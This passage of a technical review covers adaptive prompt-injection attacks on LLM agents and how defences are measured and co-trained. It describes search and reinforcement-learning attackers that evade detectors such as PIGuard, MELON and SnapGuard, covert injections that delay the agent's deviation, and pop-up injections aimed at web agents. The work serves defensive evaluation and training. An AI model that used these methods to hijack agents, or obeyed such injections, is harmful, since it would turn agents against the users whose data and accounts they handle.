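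A second attempt can make feedback useless. If the agent stays in the same mode and a failed attempt has no consequences, the blind attacker can try both injections and always succeed. If the agent draws a new mode before each attempt, the blind attacker succeeds at least once with probability 3/4, while the observing attacker still needs only one attempt. Feedback is most useful when attempts are few or the agent's behaviour varies. The draw between detectors A and B had to stay secret for the same reason.

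The inequality assumes a fixed agent. If the agent changes its behaviour because it knows the attacker is watching, the two sides no longer involve the same opponent. The result is also about the best possible policies, and *CoER* notes that it does not guarantee that a learned attacker will gain from feedback, although the paper's own attacker did succeed more often with it. Denying the attacker feedback is not a reliable defence either. Lu and colleagues trained an adversary that could not see the victim's actions and could only append messages to the victim's observations, yet it disrupted the victim's learning. In their experiments, the victim trained with the messages present, whereas a deployed agent usually encounters an injection for the first time.

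### Regret against an attacker who responds

Developers can update an agent between runs, and attackers will respond to the update. To judge a series of updates, a developer needs to know how much better some other policy would have done. The usual measure, external regret, compares the actual results with those of the best fixed policy against the same attacks. That comparison is misleading if attackers would have responded differently to a different policy.

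Suppose the defender always runs detector B, the attacker can see this, and the attacker always responds with injection style 1, which gets through 60% of the time. Detector A would have let through only 10% of those same injections, so the defender's external regret is 0.5 per page, which would favour switching to A if the attacker didn't adapt. Policy regret accounts for the attacker's response to the switch. Against A, the attacker would have used style 2, which gets through 80% of the time. B is therefore the better of these two fixed choices, and the defender's policy regret is zero.

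Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, defines policy regret over $T$ runs as

$$\text{PR}(T) = \max_{\pi^*}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V^{\pi^*}\!\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big) - V^{\pi^t}\!\big(g^t\big) \Big]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(g)$ is the learner's expected reward in one run with policy $\pi$ against attack policy $g$. In run $t$, the learner used $\pi^t$ and the attacker used $g^t$. The term $R_\infty(\pi^*)$ is the response the attacker would have settled on if the learner had always used $\pi^*$. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that if the attacker always best-responds to the current policy, the benchmark is the learner's payoff at the Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game and at the Stackelberg equilibrium in a general-sum game.

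Learning is not always possible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that against an attacker with unlimited memory, policy regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per run never shrinks. Their proof uses an adversary that remembers the learner's policy from the very first run. Arora therefore assumes that the attacker remembers only the last $m$ policies and always responds to them by the same rule. With $H$ steps per run, his algorithm achieves, up to logarithmic factors,

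$$\text{PR}(T) \lesssim H\sqrt{\bar{\beta}_T\, d\, T} + mH$$

where $\bar{\beta}_T$ reflects how uncertain the learner is about the game. The number $d$ measures, roughly, how many policies the learner may have to try before the results let it predict the rest. The algorithm keeps each policy for a whole series of runs and discards the first $m-1$, during which the attacker is still adjusting. It chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable model consistent with the data, and abandons it early if new data contradict that model.

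Arora also proves that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{dT}$ on every game of a given complexity $d$, even when the adversary never adapts. The result is minimax-optimal in the sense that the upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on $T$ and $d$, though they differ in their dependence on $H$ and $m$. Ignoring constants, the average regret per run is about $\sqrt{d/T}$, so a learner needs about $100d$ runs to bring it down to 0.1, or 100,000 runs when $d = 1{,}000$.

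For free text, $d$ could be vastly larger. The theorem assumes finite sets of states, actions and observations, and for games without further structure Arora's bound on $d$ grows at least in proportion to the attacker's number of actions. *CoER* limits each of the attacker's responses to 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{14{,}435}$ responses of that length, so the set of actions is finite but the bound is uninformative for any feasible number of runs. Defenders may still be able to learn, because many texts have the same effect on an agent, and a model that grouped them correctly could have a much smaller $d$. Arora derives smaller bounds for some structured games, but these still grow with the number of possible observations. Even with a small $d$, the computation could be infeasible, because planning in partially observable problems is PSPACE-complete,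 and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class.

The theorem also requires the attacker to respond smoothly, so that a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in the attack. An exact best response can violate this. The attacker's best choice is style 1 when the defender uses detector A with probability just below 4/11 and style 2 when the probability is just above it, so a tiny change in the defender's policy can change the attack completely. The logistic attacker in *Beyond Best Response*, who is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one, would switch gradually.

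Finally, the learner's reward in Arora's game depends only on what the learner observes. If an agent leaks a file and nothing it later observes reveals the leak, the regret calculation omits the loss. A defender could therefore achieve low policy regret while attackers regularly stole data.

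## Measuring a defence against an attacker that adapts to it

Any attack gives only a lower bound on an agent's worst-case attack success rate, $V^*(\pi_D)$. Sampling error aside, a reported rate of 1% means the worst case is at least 1%, but it could be 90%. The figure is little evidence of how well the defence works unless the testers chose their attacks after seeing the defence and searched hard for ones that beat it.

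Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, measured how much an attacker's success rate depends on the method used to search for attacks. They trained two attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller relative of the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-70B. Both attackers started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, learned from the same 100 examples and made the same number of queries. The first, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in 5% of single attempts. The second, trained with an improved version of that method, succeeded in 87%. A developer who had tested the model against only the first attacker would have considered it robust.

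### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 1\%$, the probability of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. To keep it below 1% in 100 attempts, a defender would need to reduce $p$ to about 0.01%.

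Attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose that 1% of tasks are vulnerable to every attempt and the other 99% to none. A single attempt still succeeds on 1% of tasks, but further attempts don't raise that share. Most real cases lie between this one and full independence. If tasks differ in how vulnerable they are, and attempts on the same task are independent, putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on the share of tasks where an attack succeeds within $n$ attempts.

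Yin and colleagues' results are far below that limit. On AgentDojo, the set of tests for agents with tools, their attacker succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts. The formula would give 94% for ten attempts, but the measured figure was 38%, so some tasks must have been vulnerable to most attempts and many to none. After Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on more varied tasks, the ten-attempt rate rose to 75%, so the second group was not safe. Testers should therefore measure success at several attempt budgets, because neither the formula nor one attacker's failures can predict the rates at untested budgets.

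### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on two small agents. They optimised injections against each defence with full access to the weights, and these attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. A detector that had flagged 61% of the original injections flagged 1% of the optimised ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

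The original injections were weak. One of the agents followed only 9% of them even without a defence, so part of the rise to over 50% comes from better attacks rather than from a failure of the defences. To isolate what a defence contributes, testers have to run the same optimised attack with and without it.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, includes that comparison. It covers twelve defences, two of them mainly for jailbreaks. Three rely on the wording of the prompt, three on training, four on a separate detector and two on a secret. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed. All of their attacks repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, gets a score for it and uses the best texts so far to write the next ones. Gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search by a language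 model or human participants can drive this loop. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The gap is clear for two of the prompting defences: spotlighting, which uses delimiters to tell the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while the paper reports a success rate above 95% for the search attack against both. The results for individual models are less uniform. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 80 attacked tasks, with up to 800 queries per task for the search. The last column is the share of user tasks that Gemini completed when it was not under attack.

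| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

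On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack fails even without a defence, so only the search attack can show whether a defence helps. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini the search attack's success rate was 47% with spotlighting and 75% without a defence. That difference is larger than chance would usually produce with 80 tasks, although the search ran only once per task and its results vary considerably between runs. The researchers expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well, but their experiments do not settle this.

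On Gemini, the detector PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of user tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks much of the legitimate data will also block many attacks.

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so keeping the defence secret gave only a little protection.

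The attacker that evaded *DataSentinel* in every case used a score that included how readily the detection model returned the secret key, which a real attacker would not know. But the detection model is public, so a real attacker could compute the same score on a private copy using its own keys.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and watched the agent's steps. The participants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred people and gives the search a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded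 on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Most submissions failed. Against prompt sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked, but someone still broke the defence. If each submission independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 63%.

The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% with it, though spotlighting probably did not make the model easier to attack. Participants differed in skill and could submit as often as they liked, so those who kept trying had a large effect on the rate.

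### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker that learns from the scores of its own injections, like the one Nasr and colleagues used against *DataSentinel*, has difficulty with strong defences, because every text in a batch may fail and it then has no reason to prefer one over another. Yin and colleagues deal with this by keeping the attacker's texts varied for longer and giving rare successes more weight. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, have a second model judge which of two failed texts came closer to working. Their system, AutoInject, gives each text the reward

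$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{inj}} + \beta\, r_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{cmp}}$$

where $r_{\text{inj}}$ records whether the agent carried out the injected task, $r_{\text{user}}$ whether it also completed the user's task, and $r_{\text{cmp}}$ is the second model's estimate that the text is better than the best one so far. The middle term is optional, because an attacker often can't tell whether the user got what they wanted.

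AutoInject needs no access to the agent's weights and makes at most 260 queries for each pair of user task and injected task. The table compares its success rates with those of the best of six fixed templates.

| Target | Best template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |
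| Meta-SecAlign-70B, hardest tasks only | 3.1% | 21.9% |

Some of this advantage comes from making more attempts. In a test on banking tasks, Chen and colleagues removed the learning and the comparisons, so that an ordinary model just wrote many injections. That model still succeeded in 90.5% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 97.7% for the full system. Against the more resistant GPT-5-nano, the rates were 17.4% and 36.6%, so learning mattered much more there.

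AutoInject reached 21.9% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on the same benchmark. AutoInject faced harder tasks, made fewer queries and did not see the agent's full output, but anyone who read only its figure would still have badly underestimated what an attacker can do to this model. An adaptive test gives a better lower bound on attack success than a static test does, but it is still a lower bound.

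Yin and colleagues' attacker also works through queries alone, and its reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It needed 15,000 queries for training but wrote injections for new tasks without further optimisation. Although it had trained on only one kind of question answering, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly every case across 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B. On InjecAgent, a simpler agent benchmark that tests a single decision, it succeeded in 95% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, where the fixed attacks never worked. The 24% on AgentDojo is much lower because the agent there has to choose the right tool and fill in the correct recipient or amount.

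In the same study, the detector *DataSentinel* reduced the attacker's single-attempt success rate from 92% to 52% with Qwen3-4B as the backend model, one of the best results among seven defences. It also reduced the model's accuracy on clean data from 74% to 55%, the largest loss among the seven. Both effects come mostly from long documents. On the seven benchmarks with shorter texts, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time on average. On the six with long texts, it succeeded only 18% of the time, but the detector also reduced accuracy on clean data from 48% to 13%. It seems to have stopped attacks on long documents largely by rejecting the documents.

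### Pop-ups aimed at web agents

Web agents often work from screenshots, so an attacker can place the injection in a pop-up. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of agent, one that receives only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. The pop-ups look like ordinary notices, but the button leads to an attacker's page or starts a download, and its address does not appear in the screenshot. The attacker was a language model that had information about how each defence worked. It had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up, using the defence's explanations or the agent's reactions. The researchers then tested the selected page in three new runs, which is good practice because a page that worked once during the search may have done so by chance.

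After the attacks were adapted, the agents did what the attacker wanted in about 92% of runs on average, across ten defences for the first kind of agent and eleven for the second. That average is a poor measure of the effect of adaptation, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 92% and 89% of the time without a defence, and most defences hardly changed this. Adaptation mattered where a defence had worked, as with SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an injection. SnapGuard had held the original pop-ups to 24% on screenshot-only agents and 16% on the others, and adaptation raised these rates to 78% and 81%.

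Zhang and colleagues also record whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and finally enters a password, grants a permission or downloads a file. With SnapGuard and the original pop-ups, screenshot-only agents reached the attacker's page in 77% of the runs that included such a page but never interacted with it. All the successful attacks were downloads that started with a single click. Counting the first click as success would have missed most of SnapGuard's effect.

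In a last experiment, the researchers retrained another detector, WARD, on the attack pages. It then stopped every attack, but the share of harmless pop-ups it flagged rose from 1% to 39% in screenshot-only agents and to 77% in the others. The attacks it stopped used the original pop-ups, which it had seen in training, so the result doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who adapts again.

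### Tests by a laboratory

OpenAI has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs used, and used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as OpenAI's frontier model from four months earlier.

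How much a sixfold improvement helps depends on the original failure rate. If the rate fell from 6% to 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still succeed at least once with probability 63%, down from 99.8%. If it fell from 0.06% to 0.01%, the probability would drop from about 6% to 1%. The benchmark also covers direct injections, whereas an agent that reads web pages mostly faces indirect ones. The GPT-5.6 system card from OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. This gives a sense of how much compute a laboratory can devote to such searches, although those jailbreaks are attacks by users, not injections.

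### Objections and replies

Nasr and colleagues set a limit of 800 queries, though critics can argue that no real service would let an attacker make that many unnoticed. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how easily, and that a defence is not secure if a day of computation on a cluster can break it. Their attacks also needed far fewer queries than the limit. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard.

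An attacker can also develop an injection on another model and send only the finished text to the target, though how well this works varies a lot. Chen and colleagues optimised injections against GPT-5-nano and then used them on other models with the same injected task. The injections succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The objection is therefore partly valid when the attacker has neither a copy of the target nor a close substitute.

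The amount of feedback the attacker gets is a more serious problem for some of these tests. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants an injection in a document normally does not see the agent's full output, which Nasr and colleagues' search uses. With less feedback, an attacker may do much worse. But the attacker can often still learn whether the injected task succeeded, which is the most important signal. For example, an attacker who tells the agent to send them an email knows when it arrives.

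Automatic scoring can also inflate success rates. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which did not show a real weakness, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Yin and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an attack worked on the question-answering benchmarks. AgentDojo's programs are more reliable because they check what the agent did.

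The results do not cover every model or design. Many of the models tested are small or old, and benchmarks can leave out behaviour that protects users. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo does not support, so Chen and colleagues suggest confirmation requests as a possible defence. Their study and that of Nasr and colleagues also leave out agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted data.

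### What a report should state

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's access, budget and feedback, and how the testers determined success. The four main studies differ on all of these.

| | Access | Budget | Feedback | Check for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Queries | 800 per task | Agent's output, detector's score | Program |
| Chen and colleagues | Queries | 260 per pair of tasks | Success of the injected task, optionally of the user's task | Program |
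| Yin and colleagues | Queries | 15,000 in training, then 10 per case | Success or failure | Language model or program |
| Zhang and colleagues | Queries, description of the defence | 10 rounds per page | Defence's explanation or agent's reactions | Page addresses, agent's actions and server logs |

The report should also give the agent's performance without an attack and the defence's false positive rate. The false positive rate can vary greatly with the choice of harmless data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the action checker DeAction raised alarms in 5 of 60 harmless runs with one kind of agent and 43 of 60 with the other. Harmless data should therefore include material that resembles an attack, such as real login notices.

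The PIGuard detector was tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro against an attacker who could make 800 queries per task and see the agent's output and the detector's confidence score. The attacker got the agent to carry out the injected task at least once on 71% of 80 tasks with the detector, compared with 100% without it. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 39% of user tasks with the detector and 74% without it. These results lack only the false positive rate, which a developer would need to tell how much of the drop in completed tasks is due to false alarms.

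## Training the agent and the attacker together

Most of the defences that adaptive attacks later broke were designed around a fixed set of attacks. In co-training, the attacker keeps learning while the agent trains, so the agent has to cope with new injections as its own behaviour changes.

The goal of co-training is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Markov game. The simplest method is to freeze one side, train the other against it, and then swap, so that the learning side always faces an ordinary decision problem. *MAGIC* uses this method against jailbreaks. In each round, the defender trains for a set number of steps against a frozen attacker, and then the attacker trains against the frozen defender.

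### Cycling, forgetting and collapse

Alternating best responses can go in circles. Suppose an agent can be trained into three versions and an attacker can write injections in three styles, with these invented attack success rates:

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Version 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Version 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with different labels, where 0 is a win for the agent, 1 a loss and 0.5 a draw. Against version 1, the attacker's best response is style 2, which always succeeds. The developer then trains version 2, which stops style 2 completely. The attacker switches to style 3, the agent to version 3, the attacker to style 1, and the agent back to version 1. Each update of the agent cuts the attack success rate from 1 to 0, so the agent appears to improve greatly in the training log, but one of the three styles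 always succeeds against the current version.

The agent also loses old defences. Version 1 stopped all style 1 injections, but version 2 lets half of them through. A real network can do the same when it trains only on the latest attacks.

One remedy is to keep a population of past attackers and train the agent against a mixture of them. Suppose a fourth version of the agent limits every attack style to a success rate of 0.2. A developer who trains only against the latest style will never choose it, because a specialised version reduces that style's rate to 0. Against an equal mixture of the three styles, each specialised version averages 0.5 and the fourth averages 0.2, so the fourth is the best response. The idea goes back to George Brown's 1951 proposal of fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the players'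 average strategies converge to an equilibrium. That guarantee does not cover a general-sum game between language models. The population is also limited to attacks that some attacker found during training.

The attacker can also collapse into repeating a few attacks that work, which leaves the agent with little to learn from. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* found that an attacker trained against a fixed model ended up using the same few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. An attacker trained against a learning opponent produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by semantic similarity, probably because an attack stops earning rewards once the opponent learns to resist it.

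### Co-training with past opponents

*CoER* trains an agent against injections in three stages. The agent and the attacker both start from Qwen3.5-9B but have separate weights.

The first stage prepares the attacker, which would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn much from its rewards. Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attack the untrained agent, and a program keeps the 3,995 conversations in which the attack succeeded. The attacker learns to imitate all 11,655 attacker turns in them. These include early attempts that failed, so the training data also contains examples of how to revise a failed injection.

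In the second stage, both sides learn by reinforcement learning. If $r$ is the side that is learning, its objective is

$$J_r(\theta_r) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,\bar{\pi}) \sim \mu_r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R_r(\tau)\big]$$

where $\theta_r$ stands for its weights, $c$ for the task configuration, $\bar{\pi}$ for the opponent and $R_r(\tau)$ for the reward at the end of the run $\tau$. The distribution $\mu_r$ determines which opponents it meets. Of the runs with injections, 40% pair the current agent with the current attacker, 25% the current agent with a past attacker, and 25% the current attacker with a past agent. The remaining 10% use fixed templates. Past versions never learn. A quarter of the 12,705 training configurations contain no attack, so the agent also practises ordinary work. The two sides don't take turns but train at the same time, using runs from versions that are at most one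 update old.

Training includes past attackers so that the agent doesn't forget how to resist them, and past agents so that the attacker sees more varied behaviour. However, each side keeps only four past versions, and the selection favours those with high recent rewards. An attacker that the agent beats easily is therefore likely to be dropped, after which training does less to maintain the agent's resistance to it.

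The third stage repairs the remaining weaknesses. The co-trained attackers target two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which act as teachers. A filter keeps runs in which the teacher completed the user's task and did not carry out the injected one. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, including 853 in which no injection appeared. Each demonstration contains a suitable action for every step, which gives the agent more detailed guidance than a single reward for the whole run.

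### What each stage contributed

The main test uses 1,187 attacked cases from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The attacker comes from the co-training, and its weights are frozen, but it adapts its injections within each run. The table gives each agent's rates in per cent, averaged over three evaluations.

| Agent | Attack success | User's task completed safely | User's task completed without an attack |
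|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3 | 39.6 | 77.9 |
| Trained against fixed templates | 31.0 | 46.7 | 75.6 |
| Co-trained, no past opponents | 28.1 | 52.9 | 80.0 |
| Co-trained with past opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 | 79.2 |
| Co-trained, then demonstrations | 0.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

Training against past opponents helped the agent only slightly. In a separate comparison, 338 attacks succeeded against the agent trained without past opponents, and 313 succeeded against the agent trained when both sides faced them. Each variant was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The attacker seems to have gained more. In runs where the untrained agent reached an injection, the attacker trained without past opponents succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the attacker trained when both sides faced them.

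The demonstrations made the largest difference, but their effect depended on the co-training. The next table compares attack success rates, in per cent, against agents that learned from the same teachers with the same number of demonstrations and updates.

| Starting point | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 15.0 | 6.0 |
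| Co-trained agent | 9.0 | 0.3 |

Without any co-training, demonstrations under fixed attacks cut the share of cases in which the agent carried out the injected task from about 41% to 15%. Co-training then helped by providing a better starting point and by producing attacks that drew more useful demonstrations from the teachers. The result also owes much to the teachers, one of which, GLM-5.2, carried out the injected task in only 0.4% of the same cases. A laboratory that wants to protect its strongest model would have no stronger teacher for that model to copy.

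Average performance on clean tasks hardly changed, but performance in individual areas did. In another test without an attack, the agent completed 11 of 16 banking tasks, down from 15, and 12 of 20 shopping tasks, up from 7. These counts are small, but they suggest that the average is a poor guide for a developer who needs a banking assistant.

### Attackers from outside the training

The attacker in the main test is closely related to those that produced the demonstrations, so the 0.2% may reflect the agent's familiarity with this family of attackers. *CoER* also reports results on AgentLAB, a benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could revise each one once if it failed. The attack success rate was 37.4% against the untrained agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the demonstrations. The third stage almost eliminated successful attacks by the co-trained attacker but barely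 reduced those by GPT-5.4. AgentLAB also uses attack goals that were absent from training, which may also contribute to the difference.

The final agent was weaker even against some attackers from its own training. Four of these attackers made two attempts each on every case. The first attempt succeeded on 0.25% of cases, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 4.97%. If all eight had succeeded at the first attempt's rate, they could have compromised at most 2% of cases, so some of the later attempts must have had higher success rates.

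The researchers also froze the final agent and trained the attacker further, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker started at 0.36% and had very few successes to learn from. A method designed for rare successes, such as the one Yin and colleagues developed, would be a harder test.

### Searching for covert injections

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CODEL* that the injections in most benchmarks are too easy to recognise because they demand a harmful action immediately. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the request looked like part of the user's task and the agent took several normal steps before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the target tool the same. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2%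 against TSGuard, a guard model that checks each of the agent's steps.

They measure how covert a successful attack is by its latency. If the injection enters at step $t_{\text{inj}}$ and the agent first departs from the user's task at step $t_{\text{dev}}$, the normalised latency is

$$\tilde{\Lambda} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\; t_{\text{dev}} - t_{\text{inj}})}{\text{length of the longer run}}\right)$$

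where the two runs are the attacked one and a clean run of the same task. If the injection enters at step 2, the agent departs from the task at step 5, and the longer run has ten steps, the latency is 0.3.

The attacker here is a search procedure, with an unmodified GLM-5.2 writing the texts. For each task, the search builds a tree whose levels are the step at which to inject, the general method and the exact text. It repeatedly walks down the tree, tries an injection on the current agent and records the result along the path. At each fork it takes the branch $v$ with the highest score

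$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde{\Lambda}_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ counts the visits to the branch, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ the successful ones and $N_u$ the visits to the fork. $\tilde{\Lambda}_v$ is the average latency of the successes. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and $C$ sets its weight.

Suppose the search has tried two branches ten times each. The first succeeded eight times with an average latency of 0.1, so its first term is 0.08. The second succeeded three times with an average latency of 0.5, so its first term is 0.15 and the search selects the second branch. An injection that works at once has a latency of zero and adds nothing to the score, however reliable it is. The agent may therefore encounter few of these injections in later rounds.

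After each search, the agent trains on the attacks found. In the first round, it imitates clean runs, runs in which the attack failed, and corrected versions of runs in which the attack succeeded. It then trains by reinforcement learning, generating eight responses to the same situation, and language models score each response for safety and for progress on the user's task. A response gains 2 points for refusing the injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. Badly formatted actions receive small penalties.

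The training procedure standardises each kind of score separately across the eight responses before adding them, so that the large safety scores don't outweigh the progress scores. This also removes much of the intended severity of the penalty for successful attacks. If the eight responses include only refusals and successful attacks, scores of 2 and −8 standardise to the same values as 1 and −1. The size of the penalty matters only when some responses receive the intermediate score of −0.5, which is given to unclear cases. Latency also affects training, because updates from covert attacks count for up to 2.5 times as much.

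Yang and colleagues compared their agent with nine other defences on three benchmarks. The table gives selected results on AgentDojo, in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent's model. RETA trains an agent against attacks optimised on a frozen model, and SecOPD trains one by distillation.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed without an attack | User's task completed safely under attack |
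|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| MELON | 8.5 | 27.3 | 17.0 |
| RETA | 11.9 | 61.8 | 51.7 |
| SecOPD | 4.6 | 27.3 | 34.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8 | 45.6 | 60.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |

The co-trained agent's main advantage over the best baselines is that it completes more tasks, since SecOPD stops almost as many attacks. With Llama-3.1-8B, three baselines had lower attack success rates than the co-trained agent's 5.1%, but they completed far fewer tasks. The reward for progress seems important, because without it the share of tasks completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%. Language models simulated the tools and judged the outcomes, so the figures are not directly comparable with AgentDojo results from other studies.

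The training took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, and the attacker's model cost roughly $20. *CoER* used 56 GPUs for its reinforcement learning stage alone.

### Freezing one side at a time

When the agent and the attacker both learn, a change in the attack success rate can come from either one. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating the training with one side frozen.

| What learns | Attack success at the start | Later attack success |
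|---|---|---|
| Agent and attacker | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
| Agent only, against AgentDojo's original attacks | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The agent stayed the same in the last run, which shows that the search finds better attacks. Without latency in its score, the search levelled off at about 51%, so looking for covert injections also led to more successful ones. The second run shows how quickly an agent can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks. Once it resists nearly all of them, it learns very little from further training.

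For the agent trained on fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell to 0% in training but was 9.7% in the final test. The co-trained agent's rate was 3.2% in training and 4.2% in the test, so comparing only the training curves would have favored the agent that did worse in the test.

The first run's fall to 3.2% is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The agent may have become robust in general, or it may have learned to resist only one attacker. The attacker may also have stopped producing new kinds of attack. The rate can also rise while the agent improves. During training in *CoER*, the attacker's success rate rose from 29.3% in the first quarter of the recorded runs to 39.9% in the last, even though tests against a fixed attacker showed that the agent had improved. To find out whether an agent is becoming more robust, developers need to test every version against the same attackers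 and then attack the final version with methods not used in its training.

Yang and colleagues tested their co-trained agent on two suites that adapt injections to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign. The co-trained agent's rates were two to three times higher than in the main test. Both suites build on AgentDojo, which also supplied the training tasks, so the agent faced new attacks in familiar surroundings. The agent also did best on LatentDojo, a set of 132 covert attacks, but Yang and colleagues generated these with their own search procedure, so the result is weaker evidence about other attackers.

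### Design choices from jailbreak research

Co-training against injections grew out of similar work on jailbreaks, in which the attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and the defender should refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Three studies set up this contest differently. One of them, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), presents a method called AdvGame.

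| | Models | Order of training | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* | One model in both roles | Both roles together | Zero-sum, plus rewards for format and for keeping the request's intent |
| Paulus and colleagues | Two separate models | Both together | Not zero-sum |
| *MAGIC* | Two separate models | Alternating | Zero-sum, plus a format reward for the attacker |

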